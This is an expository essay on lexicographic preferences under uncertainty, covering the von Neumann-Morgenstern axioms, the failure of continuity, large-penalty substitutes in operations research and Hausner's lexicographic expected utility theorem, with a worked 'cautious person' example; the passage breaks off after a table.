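# Lexicographic Preferences under Uncertainty and the von Neumann-Morgenstern Axioms

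## Priority orderings, lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

A lexicographic preference ranks options by their most important feature and uses the next feature only to break exact ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second letter only among words that share the first. Such a preference is easy to follow when outcomes are certain, but it is harder to reconcile with the usual theory of choice when the options are gambles.

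A person might refuse any added risk of a disaster, whatever the gain, and compare sums of money only when the options are equally safe. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) gives the example of a person who might prefer winning $1 for certain to any gamble between winning $2 and being executed, however small the chance of execution.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Even if an outcome has a very low utility, a small enough probability of it makes only a small difference to the average, so any improvement is worth some positive risk. The person above disagrees, but she is not obviously confused. She can compare any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. Expected utility theory rests on a few seemingly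 modest conditions, so she must violate at least one of them. The open questions are which one she violates and whether a workable theory of her choices remains without it.

### Preferences and priority orders

A preference relation ranks options two at a time. The notation p ≽ q means that a person considers p at least as good as q. If p ≽ q holds but q ≽ p does not, the person strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the person is indifferent between p and q, written p ∼ q. Someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk has the preference tea ≻ coffee ≻ milk, which gives the order of the drinks but not how much better the person likes one than another.

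A lexicographic order ranks lists of numbers by the first entry in which they differ. The list (a₁, ..., a_K) ranks above (b₁, ..., b_K) if aᵢ > bᵢ at some place i and aⱼ = bⱼ at every earlier place j. So (3, 0) ranks above (2, 1000), and (3, 5) ranks above (3, 4). Place i in the list is called level i. A traveller who ranks flights by number of stops, and by price only when the number of stops is equal, has a two-level lexicographic preference. She takes a direct flight at $900 over a one-stop flight at $200, and the cheaper of two direct flights.

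Each flight has one list, but a gamble may end in any of several outcomes, each with its own list, so it is not clear which list belongs to the gamble.

### Lotteries and mixtures

A lottery assigns a non-negative probability to each outcome, and these probabilities sum to one. The number of outcomes is finite throughout. With three outcomes, the lottery (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) yields the first with probability 0.2, the second with 0.5 and the third with 0.3. An outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery, with probability one on that outcome.

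A mixture of two lotteries p and q, written ap + (1 - a)q, is the lottery that gives p with probability a and q with probability 1 - a. One can picture it as a two-stage gamble in which the first draw selects p or q and the second plays out the selected lottery. The probability of each outcome x under the mixture is a·p(x) + (1 - a)·q(x). *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses the example p = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with a = 0.6. The first outcome then has probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

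Under this definition, a two-stage gamble and a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities are the same lottery, so nobody can prefer one to the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where they made this equivalence a separate axiom. They saw that the axiom comes close to ruling out pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself, but judged it legitimate unless economists acquired a much more refined psychology. The person who refuses every added risk of disaster is not a counterexample to this axiom, because she may gamble happily when disaster is not a possible outcome.

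Preferences over mixtures contain information that a ranking of sure outcomes lacks. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's example, a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk chooses between a cup of coffee and a glass that will hold tea or milk with equal probability. If she takes the coffee, it is natural to conclude that she prefers coffee to milk more strongly than she prefers tea to coffee. She only has to choose between two options, without estimating how strong any preference is.

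### The four axioms

The theory places four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries. In each, p, q and r stand for any lotteries whatever.

Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries p and q, so that p ≽ q, q ≽ p, or both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one may doubt whether real people can always do this. They added that a mathematical theory is still possible without completeness, using a many-dimensional utility instead of a single number, though they thought it more complicated and less satisfactory. A strict priority ordering also uses lists of numbers, but it satisfies completeness, because any two lists of equal length are either identical or ranked.

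Transitivity requires that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r, which rules out cycles of strict preference. The usual objection to someone who violates it is that she would pay for a series of trades, each an improvement by her own ranking, and finish worse off than she began.

Independence concerns mixtures. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. For any a with 0 < a ≤ 1,

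if p ≻ q, then ap + (1 - a)r ≻ aq + (1 - a)r,

and if p ∼ q, then ap + (1 - a)r ∼ aq + (1 - a)r.

The argument for independence uses the two-stage picture. With probability 1 - a, both mixtures lead to r, so her choice between them matters only in the event that leads to p or to q. She ought therefore to rank the mixtures as she ranks p and q. Many people nonetheless make choices that conflict with independence, most famously in the gambles that Maurice Allais devised, and much of the later literature on choice under risk is about weakening the axiom.

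Many statements of the independence axiom omit the indifference half. Fishburn, for example, assumes only the strict half and proves the other from it. But his proof also uses continuity, the remaining axiom, so it doesn't work if continuity is dropped.

Continuity has two common forms. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state it with an exact tie:

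if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there is a probability c such that cp + (1 - c)r ∼ q.

In words, if one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. If tea is best and milk worst, there is some chance of tea rather than milk, 0.7 perhaps, that the person would swap for a sure cup of coffee and back again. The other form, which Fishburn uses, has two strict comparisons in place of the tie:

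if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that ap + (1 - a)r ≻ q and q ≻ bp + (1 - b)r.

Here the first mixture is mostly p, with little enough r to remain better than q, and the second is mostly r, with little enough p to remain worse than q. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms take this strict form. They explain that however desirable a thing may be, "one can make its influence as weak as desired" by giving it a small enough chance. The same is true of undesirable things. Many authors call the condition the Archimedean axiom, after the property of ordinary numbers that enough copies of a small quantity will exceed any large one.

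Given the other three axioms, the two forms are equivalent. Suppose the mixture with weight c on p ties with q. By independence, a mixture with more weight on p is better than q and one with less is worse, so a can be any weight strictly between c and 1, and b any weight strictly between 0 and c. For the converse, Fishburn shows that there is exactly one weight on p above which mixtures of p and r are better than q and below which they are worse. The mixture at that weight cannot be better than q, because the strict form would then allow a slightly smaller weight that was still better. By the mirror-image argument it cannot be worse either, so it ties with q.

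The word "strictly" in the premise is easy to overlook, but it matters. In Li's version of the theorem for Lean 4, a computer program that checks mathematical proofs, the premise of continuity is only that p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q can be the same lottery as p. The axiom then requires some mixture of p with the worse lottery r to be better than p itself, which independence forbids. As printed, Li's axioms can all hold only for a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. A proof checker confirms that conclusions follow from axioms, but readers have to judge whether the axioms are the intended ones.

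### The theorem

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects these conditions to numbers. A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to every lottery, with two properties. It agrees with her ranking, so that p ≽ q exactly when u(p) ≥ u(q). And it is linear, which means that

u(ap + (1 - a)q) = a·u(p) + (1 - a)·u(q)

for all lotteries p and q and every probability a. It follows from linearity that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, u(p) = p(x₁)u(x₁) + ... + p(xₙ)u(xₙ), and this average is the expected utility.

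The function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. If u represents a person's preferences, another linear function u′ also represents them if and only if u′ = ku + m for some numbers k > 0 and m. For the drinker who finds a sure coffee exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of milk, setting milk at 0 and tea at 1 puts coffee at 0.7, while setting milk at 10 and tea at 30 puts coffee at 24. On every such scale, coffee lies seven tenths of the way from milk to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare this to temperature when physicists had a thermometer but no absolute zero, and the starting point of the scale and the size of a degree were both conventions.

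The axioms concern only a person's preferences between lotteries, and these numbers summarise those preferences rather than measure satisfaction. Fishburn reports that reading them as amounts of satisfaction was one source of a misunderstanding of the theory that took about a decade to clear up. The theorem can apply to someone who has never calculated an average or heard of utility. The book's first edition, in 1944, stated the axioms without a proof, which followed in the second edition of 1947.

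The theorem holds in both directions, so if no linear utility function fits a person's preferences, those preferences violate at least one of the four axioms.

### A running example

Four outcomes and two priority levels are enough for the example of the cautious person from the opening. Level 1 is avoiding disaster, and level 2 is everything else she cares about.

| Outcome | Level 1 | Level 2 |
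|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 10 |
| Modest | 0 | 4 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Disaster | -1 | 0 |

To rank lotteries, she calculates the expected utility at each level and compares the resulting lists lexicographically. Economists call this rule lexicographic expected utility. A lottery with probability 0.9 of good and 0.1 of disaster has the level 1 value 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (-1) = -0.1 and the level 2 value 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so its list is (-0.1, 9). She prefers the modest outcome for certain, whose list is (0, 4), because 0 is greater than -0.1 and the comparison stops at level 1. She would even prefer the poor outcome for certain, whose list is (0, 0), to this lottery. Yet she has no general dislike of risk, since she prefers an even chance of good or poor, whose list is (0, 5), to a sure modest outcome.

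The level 1 entry is always minus the probability of disaster, so two lotteries are compared at level 2 only when disaster is equally likely under both. The level 2 utility of disaster can therefore be any number, since it adds the same amount to each side of the comparison. Blume and colleagues describe a similar example, devised by John Chipman, in which the disaster is an investor's financial ruin. The investor minimises the probability of ruin and, among gambles with equal probability of ruin, maximises expected wealth.

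Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were aware that utility might be lexicographic but did not develop the idea in their book. Blume and colleagues trace lexicographic utility in economics to a remark on page 631 of that book, and Hausner worked out the theory in 1954.

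## Why a single expected utility function cannot express a strict priority

The cautious person in the running example prefers good to modest and modest to disaster. Continuity therefore requires her to be indifferent between modest and some mixture of good and disaster. Let e be the probability of disaster in such a mixture and 1 - e the probability of good. The list for the mixture is (-e, 10(1 - e)), and the list for modest is (0, 4).

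If e is greater than 0, even if it is only 0.000001, the first entry for the mixture is below 0, so the comparison stops at level 1 and she prefers modest. If e is 0, the mixture is just the good outcome. The first entries are then equal, and she prefers the mixture because 10 is greater than 4. She is not indifferent at any value of e, so her preferences violate continuity.

The strict form of the axiom also fails. It requires one mixture that is better than modest and one that is worse. Every mixture with a positive chance of disaster is worse than modest, so the worse mixture exists but the better one does not.

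The numbers 10 and 4 hardly matter. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a paper about reward functions for artificial agents, gives a general version of the argument. Its "Safety First" axiom posits a disaster so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Call a lottery safe if it has no chance of disaster, and suppose that a person prefers one safe lottery p to another safe lottery q. Any mixture of p with disaster is then worse than q, however small the probability of disaster, which violates continuity. The argument needs two safe lotteries that she ranks unequally. A person who cared only about avoiding disaster would satisfy continuity, because minus the probability of disaster would be an expected utility function for her.

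Her preferences also jump between lotteries that all carry risk, so they can't be explained simply by a special value placed on certainty, which many people seem to show in Allais's gambles. She prefers the poor outcome, with list (0, 0), to a lottery q with probability 0.9 of good and 0.1 of disaster, with list (-0.1, 9). She prefers q in turn to a lottery r with probability 0.8 of poor and 0.2 of disaster, with list (-0.2, 0). If poor is mixed with r, she prefers the mixture to q when poor has a weight above one half and q to the mixture when the weight is below one half, because she prefers whichever has the lower probability of disaster. At exactly one half, the mixture has the list (-0.1, 0) and is still worse than q. As the weight on poor rises, the mixture therefore goes from worse than q to better without ever being equal to it. Game Theory 101's *The Continuity Axiom*, a short lecture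 note, explains that the axiom gets its name from ruling out a discontinuous jump in preferences over lotteries.

### Why independence survives

Write V₁(p) and V₂(p) for the expected utilities of a lottery p at the two levels. Each of them is an ordinary probability-weighted average, so each is linear. For any lotteries p, q and r and any weight a above 0,

Vᵢ(ap + (1 - a)r) - Vᵢ(aq + (1 - a)r) = a(Vᵢ(p) - Vᵢ(q)).

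The third lottery r contributes the same amount to both sides and cancels, so mixing with r multiplies each difference between p and q by the positive number a. Zero differences stay zero and the others keep their signs, so the first level at which the two lotteries differ is unchanged and still favours the same lottery. If every difference is zero, they all remain zero, so the indifference half of the axiom also holds.

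For example, the differences between modest and the gamble with probability 0.1 of disaster are 0.1 and -5. Mixing each in equal parts with the poor outcome halves the differences to 0.05 and -2.5, and she still prefers the mixture with modest.

Independence also requires her priority to hold when some risk of disaster is unavoidable. Suppose someone refuses any chance of disaster when a safe option is available, but weighs risks against gains when none is. He prefers modest to a lottery with probability 0.9999 of good and 0.0001 of disaster. Then he learns that disaster will happen with probability one half whatever he chooses, and that his choice matters only if it doesn't. Both options are now risky, so he weighs them and takes the gamble. His ranking has reversed because both options were mixed with disaster in the same proportion, which violates independence. To keep both the axiom and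 his refusal of the gamble, he has to refuse it at every level of background risk.

### Sure outcomes and linear utilities

Single numbers can easily express a strict priority among sure outcomes if there are finitely many of them. We can score each outcome by how many outcomes are worse, which in the running example gives good 3, modest 2, poor 1 and disaster 0. This method works for any number of levels. The traveller who puts stops before price could also use -10,000 × stops - price, as long as every flight costs less than $10,000.

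These numbers only record the order of the outcomes, so their averages do not rank lotteries correctly. A lottery with a 0.9 probability of good and a 0.1 probability of disaster averages 2.7, which is higher than the 2 for modest, but the cautious person prefers modest.

No other choice of numbers helps. Suppose that u is a linear utility and that it ranks the sure outcomes correctly, so that u(good) > u(modest) > u(disaster). The utility of the mixture with disaster probability e is

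u(good) - e(u(good) - u(disaster)),

and this is greater than u(modest) whenever

e < (u(good) - u(modest)) / (u(good) - u(disaster)).

The right-hand side is one positive number divided by another, so it is positive, and there is always some chance of disaster small enough for the gamble to have the higher expected utility. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0, any chance below one third is small enough. Lowering the utility of disaster reduces this threshold but never brings it to zero.

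This argument assumes linearity, but using a function that is not an average does not solve the problem. Adding a bonus of 1,000 to the expected utility of every safe lottery would put the safe lotteries on top whatever the gains on offer. But the cautious person also prefers every lottery with a 10 per cent risk of disaster to every lottery with an 11 per cent risk, so the function would need another jump between those, another between 10 and 10.5 per cent, and ultimately a separate one at every probability.

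### No real-valued function at all

A single expected utility function cannot express this strict priority because there are too many probabilities. For each probability s of avoiding disaster, where 0 < s ≤ 1, there are two lotteries. One gives good with probability s, the other gives poor with probability s, and both give disaster otherwise. Their lists are (-(1 - s), 10s) and (-(1 - s), 0), so she prefers the one with good.

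Suppose some function f, of any form, assigns a real number to every lottery and agrees with her ranking. Then f gives the lottery with good a higher number than the lottery with poor, and we call the interval between these two numbers the interval for s.

If t is a probability of safety greater than s, she prefers poor with probability t to good with probability s, because disaster is less likely. So the bottom of the interval for t is above the top of the interval for s, and the two intervals do not overlap. For instance, the whole interval for 0.91 lies above the interval for 0.90.

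Every interval on the number line, however short, contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so we can choose one from each interval. Because the intervals do not overlap, different probabilities of safety get different rational numbers. But the rational numbers are countable, meaning that we can list them in a sequence numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable. There are therefore too few rational numbers to give each probability a different one, so f cannot exist.

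Shakerinava and colleagues note that a square and a line have equally many points, but that no mapping from the lexicographically ordered square to the line preserves the order. A single number can therefore encode a pair of numbers, but only by changing how some pairs are ranked.

If the probabilities were limited to fractions, there would be countably many lotteries, and a real-valued function could represent the preference. We can list the lotteries as p₁, p₂, p₃, ... and define f(p) as the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every pₖ that is worse than p. If p is better than q, then everything worse than q is also worse than p, and q itself adds a further amount to f(p), so f(p) is greater than f(q). No linear function works even in this case, because there are positive fractions below any positive threshold. Uncountably many lotteries are therefore needed to rule out every real-valued function, but not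 to rule out linear ones.

Game Theory 101 describes a buyer who ranks cars by horsepower and considers colour, on a continuous scale from white to red, only when horsepower is equal. Expected utility cannot represent these preferences, according to the note. In fact, no utility function can, even if the buyer never faces a gamble, because each amount of horsepower would need its own interval of numbers.

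Economists usually approach this subject through theorems that Gerard Debreu proved in the 1950s. In 1954 he showed, roughly, that a complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous real-valued utility function if the set of options is connected and has a countable subset with members arbitrarily close to every option. The set of lotteries over finitely many outcomes meets both conditions, and the lotteries with rational probabilities form such a subset.

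Debreu's continuity condition requires that if every lottery in a convergent sequence is at least as good as q, their limit must be too, and likewise for "at most as good". The cautious person violates this condition when a sequence of mixtures gives disaster with probability 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and good otherwise. That person finds every mixture worse than modest, but finds their limit, the good outcome, better than modest. Taken alone, Debreu's condition is stronger than one about mixtures, but *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) proves that the two are equivalent in the standard models, given those models' other assumptions.

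Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. The man who gives safe lotteries a bonus of 1,000 has discontinuous preferences, but a utility function can still represent them. Any real-valued representation does require a countable set of options such that, whenever p is better than q, some member z of the set is at least as good as q and at most as good as p. For the cautious person, any lottery ranked between "good with probability s" and "poor with probability s" must also avoid disaster with probability exactly s. She would therefore need a different z for each s, and there are uncountably many values of s.

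### Exact ties and continuity

Continuity places a requirement on every triple of ranked lotteries. Bauch (2024), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, shows that indifference among a few lotteries can replace this requirement. Suppose there are n outcomes and a person's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. The preferences are then continuous if and only if there are n - 1 equally good lotteries that span a hyperplane.

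A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle with one sure outcome at each corner, and a hyperplane is a straight line. Two points determine a line, so the condition requires only that the person be indifferent between two different lotteries.

The cautious person is never indifferent between two different lotteries over the outcomes good, modest and disaster. She is indifferent only if both lotteries have the same probability of disaster, d, and the same level 2 value. If g is the probability of good, the level 2 value is 10g + 4(1 - d - g), or 4(1 - d) + 6g. Two lotteries with the same d and the same level 2 value must therefore have the same g, which makes them the same lottery.

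A single tie would be enough to make her an expected utility maximiser. Suppose she found modest exactly as good as a lottery with probability 0.999 of good and 0.001 of disaster. In Bauch's proof, independence implies that every mixture of modest and this lottery is as good as either, so the segment between them consists of ties. Independence also lets us extend this segment in a straight line to the edges of the triangle.

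Ties in one part of the triangle imply parallel ties elsewhere. Suppose P and P′ are equally good, and that shifting both by the same amount in the same direction gives Q and Q′. The even mixture of P and Q′ is then the same lottery as the even mixture of P′ and Q. By independence, that lottery is as good as the even mixture of P and Q, because P and P′ are equally good. So mixing P with Q′ is as good as mixing P with Q, and by independence again, Q and Q′ are equally good. Parallel lines of ties therefore fill the triangle. For any lottery, all the better ones lie on one side of its line and all the worse ones on the other, so there can be no jump. If we keep good at 10 and modest at 4, the supposed tie also fixes the utility of disaster, because 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × u = 4 gives u = -5,990.

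With all four outcomes of the running example, the cautious person does have ties. She finds modest exactly as good as a lottery with probability 0.4 of good and 0.6 of poor, since both have the list (0, 4). But with four outcomes, expected utility requires three tied lotteries that do not lie on one line. The lotteries form a three-dimensional solid, and a tie for her imposes two equations, one for each level, so the lotteries tied with any given one lie on a line. Expected utility imposes only one equation, which leaves a plane. She has no ties that trade a small risk of disaster against some gain at level 2.

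Independence is essential to the equivalence. Bauch gives the example of a lexicographic preference modified so that all lotteries with probability exactly one half of the top-priority outcome are equally good. This preference is complete and transitive and has a hyperplane of ties, but it is still discontinuous at every other probability. Without independence, ties at one half don't imply ties at any other probability.

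With the outcomes good, modest and disaster, someone who accepts the other three axioms can keep her strict priority only if she denies that she is ever exactly indifferent between two different lotteries. It would be hard to settle by observation whether she is right about herself, because no experiment can distinguish exact indifference from a very slight preference.

### A large penalty as a substitute

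Expected utility theory cannot give avoiding disaster absolute priority, but it can give disaster a very low utility. Suppose the utilities of good, modest and poor are still 10, 4 and 0, and the utility of disaster is -M, where M is a large penalty. The mixture of good and disaster with disaster probability e has expected utility 10 - (M + 10)e, so it is better than modest when e is below 6/(M + 10).

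| Penalty M | Risk of disaster below which the gamble beats modest |
|---|---|
| 590 | 0.01 |
| 5,990 | 0.001 |
| 599,990 | 0.00001 |
| 5,999,990 | 0.000001 |

For any given positive risk, a large enough penalty rules out this gamble, but no single penalty rules it out for every positive risk. Whether an expected utility maximizer refuses therefore depends on how small the risk is, whereas the cautious person refuses however small it is.

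The risk a person will accept under a given penalty also depends on the size of the prize. With M = 5,990, she refuses the gamble at any risk above 0.001 if the good outcome is worth 10. If the good outcome is worth 10,000 instead, she prefers the gamble to the modest outcome at any risk below 9,996/15,990, or about 62 per cent.

For a finite menu of lotteries, however, a finite penalty can reproduce the lexicographic choice exactly. Write the expected utility of a lottery as its level 2 value minus M times its probability of disaster. Suppose that any two lotteries on the menu with different risks differ in risk by at least d, and that the level 2 values on the menu span a range R from lowest to highest. If p is safer than q, the penalty gives p an advantage of at least Md. The most that q can gain at level 2 is R. So p comes out ahead whenever Md > R, that is, whenever

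M > R/d.

If p and q are equally risky, the penalties cancel and the level 2 values determine their order. A large enough penalty therefore orders the whole menu as the lexicographic rule does. If level 2 values range from 0 to 10 and unequal risks differ by at least one percentage point, then R is 10, d is 0.01, and any penalty above R/d = 1,000 is large enough.

The bound is sufficient but often higher than necessary, because it allows for the case where the two lotteries closest in risk are also furthest apart at level 2. It also depends on which lotteries are on the menu. With M at 1,001, a lottery with probability 0.99 of good and 0.01 of disaster is worth 9.9 - 10.01 = -0.11, so modest ranks above it. But a lottery with probability 0.999 of good and 0.001 of disaster is worth 9.99 - 1.001 = 8.989, so it ranks well above modest. Adding this second lottery to the menu reduces the smallest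 gap in risk to 0.001, which raises the bound to 10,000.

The set of all lotteries contains risks that are arbitrarily close together, so d has no positive lower bound and no single penalty M works for all lotteries. A person could recalculate M for each new menu, but she would then be choosing lexicographically and using M to calculate her choices, because expected utility theory requires the same utility function for every menu.

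### Weights in operations research

People who use mathematical methods to plan schedules, routes and production often rank their objectives, and they have studied this substitution closely. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev describe the two traditional approaches in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*. The preemptive approach optimises the most important objective alone, then optimises the next while holding the first at its best value, and so on. The nonpreemptive approach adds all the objectives together with very unequal weights and solves a single problem.

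In linear programming, where the objectives and constraints are all linear, suitable finite weights always exist if the set of feasible plans is bounded and not empty. The set has flat sides and finitely many corners, and a linear objective always reaches its best value at some corner. The weights therefore only have to make the right corners optimal, even though there are usually infinitely many feasible plans and the gaps between them can be arbitrarily small.

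An expected utility function may still misrank plans that nobody would choose. Suppose a person can choose modest, poor, the lottery with a 0.01 risk of disaster, or any mixture of the three, and that M is 1,001. Modest has the highest expected utility and is also the lexicographic choice. But a mixture that gives modest with probability 0.999 and the risky lottery with probability 0.001 has an expected utility of almost 4, compared with 0 for poor, even though the cautious person prefers poor because it is safer. This misranking does not affect the person's choice while modest is available.

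When the set of options is curved, there may be no finite penalty that reproduces the lexicographic choice. Suppose a firm can obtain a level 2 value of √e by accepting a risk e of disaster, for any e between 0 and 1. The lexicographic choice is e = 0. With a penalty M on disaster, the firm maximises √e - Me and chooses e = 1/(4M²). A larger penalty reduces the risk the firm takes, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

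Even where suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. Cococcioni and colleagues warn that finding them can take longer than solving the objectives one after another. Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) and Sherali and Soyster's *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) are early works on the method. Their weights depend on the limits in the constraints, such as the size of a budget, so changing the budget can require new weights.

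Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, remove this dependence. They consider k ranked objectives c₁·x, ..., c_k·x, all to be minimised, with the constraints Ax ≥ b, and weight the objectives by Nᵏ⁻¹, Nᵏ⁻², ..., N, 1. If the entries of A and of the objectives are whole numbers, the weighted problem has exactly the lexicographic solutions for every b, provided that

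N ≥ 3 × Δ(A) × C.

Here Δ(A) is the largest absolute determinant of any square submatrix of A, and C is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective.

The reasoning is similar to that behind the bound R/d. From any plan that is not lexicographically best, there is a direction of improvement whose entries are whole numbers no larger than Δ(A) in absolute value. A step in that direction changes each objective by a whole number, so any objective that changes does so by at least 1, which corresponds to d. No objective changes by more than Δ(A) × C, which corresponds to R. The factor of 3 allows for all the lower objectives getting worse at once. If the plans themselves must consist of whole numbers, the proven bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of variables.

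Sugishita and Carvalho also describe a problem in which no penalty works because the gains have no limit. A leader chooses a number u, which she wants to be as low as possible, and a follower then chooses v, the lowest number that is at least -1 and at least u. The leader must ensure that v is not negative, so her best choice is u = 0. Suppose this requirement is replaced with a penalty of M for each unit by which v falls short of 0. Since v never goes below -1, the penalty never exceeds M, but the leader can keep gaining by lowering u without limit. This example contradicts a general theorem on such penalties that Henke, Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf published in 2025.

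The weights can also be too large for a computer to handle accurately. Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier (2022), in *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system*, study airlines that build pilots' monthly schedules in strict order of seniority. The most senior pilot gets the best schedule by his own scoring, the second most senior gets the best schedule compatible with that, and so on. With m pilots, one can give pilot i the weight Mᵐ⁻ⁱ, where M is an upper bound on any pilot's score. If M is 100, the most senior pilot's weight is 10¹⁶ times that of the ninth, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen significant digits. Earlier researchers had concluded that the weights were unusable for realistic numbers of pilots. Tellache and colleagues avoid them by extending the standard methods of linear programming to compare whole lists of scores, and solve instances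 from Air France with up to 150 pilots.

The weight on the senior pilot's score must be strictly greater than the largest possible difference in the junior pilot's score. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weight of 10 makes one extra point for the senior pilot equal to ten for the junior, so the senior pilot no longer has strict priority. A weight of 11 preserves that priority. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026), which puts completed repair work before travel costs, adds 1 to its calculated bound for this reason.

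Much smaller weights are sometimes enough. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) uses successive powers of 2, the smallest whole-number base that could work, and obtains the lexicographic solution in every test problem that the solver completed within the time limit. This choice is not guaranteed to work in general, so each result has to be checked against a solution found another way.

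Cococcioni and colleagues avoid searching for a finite M by giving the lower objectives infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. A single weighted sum then reproduces the priority exactly, but its values are no longer real numbers.

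## One expected utility for each level

Someone who gives up continuity but keeps the other three axioms has less freedom than one might expect. Hausner proved in 1954 that, if there are finitely many outcomes, such a person must follow lexicographic expected utility. As Blume and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are linear utilities u₁, ..., u_K such that

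p ≽ q exactly when (u₁(p), ..., u_K(p)) ≥ (u₁(q), ..., u_K(q)),

where ≥ compares the two lists lexicographically. With n outcomes, n - 1 levels are always enough.

Linear utilities at each level guarantee independence, because the third lottery cancels. Conversely, a preference that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms must follow a ranked list of expected utilities, even though none of those three axioms mentions priorities. The man who gives every safe lottery a bonus of 1,000 is not a counterexample, because he violates independence as well as continuity.

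### The proof

Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof that follows Fishburn. The probabilities of the first n - 1 outcomes determine the probability of the last, so a lottery over n outcomes is a point in a space of n - 1 dimensions. Whenever p ≻ q, the difference p - q is a direction of improvement. Let H be the set of all these differences and all sums of their positive multiples.

H does not contain zero. Suppose two improvements, p₁ - q₁ and p₂ - q₂, added up to zero. Then the even mixture of p₁ and p₂ would be the same lottery as the even mixture of q₁ and q₂. But applying independence once to each pair shows that the first mixture is strictly better than the second, which is impossible because no lottery is better than itself. The same argument works for more improvements and for unequal weights.

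We can now apply the separating hyperplane theorem, by which a convex set that does not contain zero lies on one side of some hyperplane through zero, possibly touching it. So there is a list of numbers v₁ such that v₁·a ≥ 0 for every improvement a in H, and v₁·a > 0 for at least one, where v₁·a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The entries of v₁ are the level 1 utilities of the first n - 1 outcomes, and the last outcome has utility 0.

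Some improvements may lie exactly on the hyperplane, where v₁·a = 0, so they do not change expected utility at level 1. They form a smaller set H₁ that is also convex and does not contain zero, so the theorem gives a second list v₂ for them. We repeat this until no improvements are left. Each hyperplane leaves out at least one of the remaining improvements, so the dimension falls at every step. It starts at n - 1 at most, so there are at most n - 1 steps.

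Suppose the cautious person faces only three outcomes: good, modest and disaster. A lottery is then a point (g, m), where g is the probability of good and m is the probability of modest. A change of (x, y) in these probabilities lowers the risk of disaster by x + y, so she welcomes every change with x + y > 0. If x + y = 0, she welcomes the change when x > 0, because it moves probability from modest to good. The set H of changes she welcomes is therefore the half-plane x + y > 0 together with the half of its edge where x > 0.

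The line along that edge is the only one with all of H on one side, so v₁ must be a positive multiple of (1, 1). Taking v₁ = (1, 1) gives good and modest a level 1 utility of 1 and disaster a level 1 utility of 0. The remaining improvements have the form (x, -x) with x > 0, and v₂ = (10, 4) gives them the positive value 6x, so the process stops after two levels. For an expected utility maximiser who is not indifferent to everything, H is a half-plane without its edge, so the process stops after one level.

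Some preferences over n outcomes need all n - 1 levels. With four outcomes, for example, a person might minimise the probability of disaster, then of a poor outcome, then of a modest one. A fourth level would be redundant, because two lotteries that agree on those three probabilities are the same lottery.

The theorem needs both halves of the independence axiom. Consider someone who minimises the risk of disaster and, between lotteries with the same positive risk, prefers the higher level 2 value, but is indifferent between all safe lotteries. He satisfies the strict half, because mixing never removes a risk entirely. But he is indifferent between good and modest, yet prefers an equal mixture of good and disaster to an equal mixture of modest and disaster. No list of linear utilities represents his preferences, because each utility would have to be equal for good and modest, and would then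 be equal for the two mixtures.

### What the numbers mean

A single linear utility is unique up to its scale and starting point. In a ranked list there is one more freedom, because we can also add any multiple of the higher levels to a lower one. Another list of K utilities represents the same preferences if and only if, for each level k,

u′ₖ = aₖ₁u₁ + aₖ₂u₂ + ... + aₖₖuₖ + bₖ, with aₖₖ > 0.

(This assumes that no level in the list is redundant.) The extra terms don't change the ranking because level k is used to compare two lotteries only if they tie at every higher level, and then the extra terms are the same for both.

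In the running example, suppose we double level 2, add 3 and subtract 100 times level 1.

| Outcome | Original list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Good | (0, 10) | (0, 23) |
| Modest | (0, 4) | (0, 11) |
| Poor | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Disaster | (-1, 0) | (-1, 103) |

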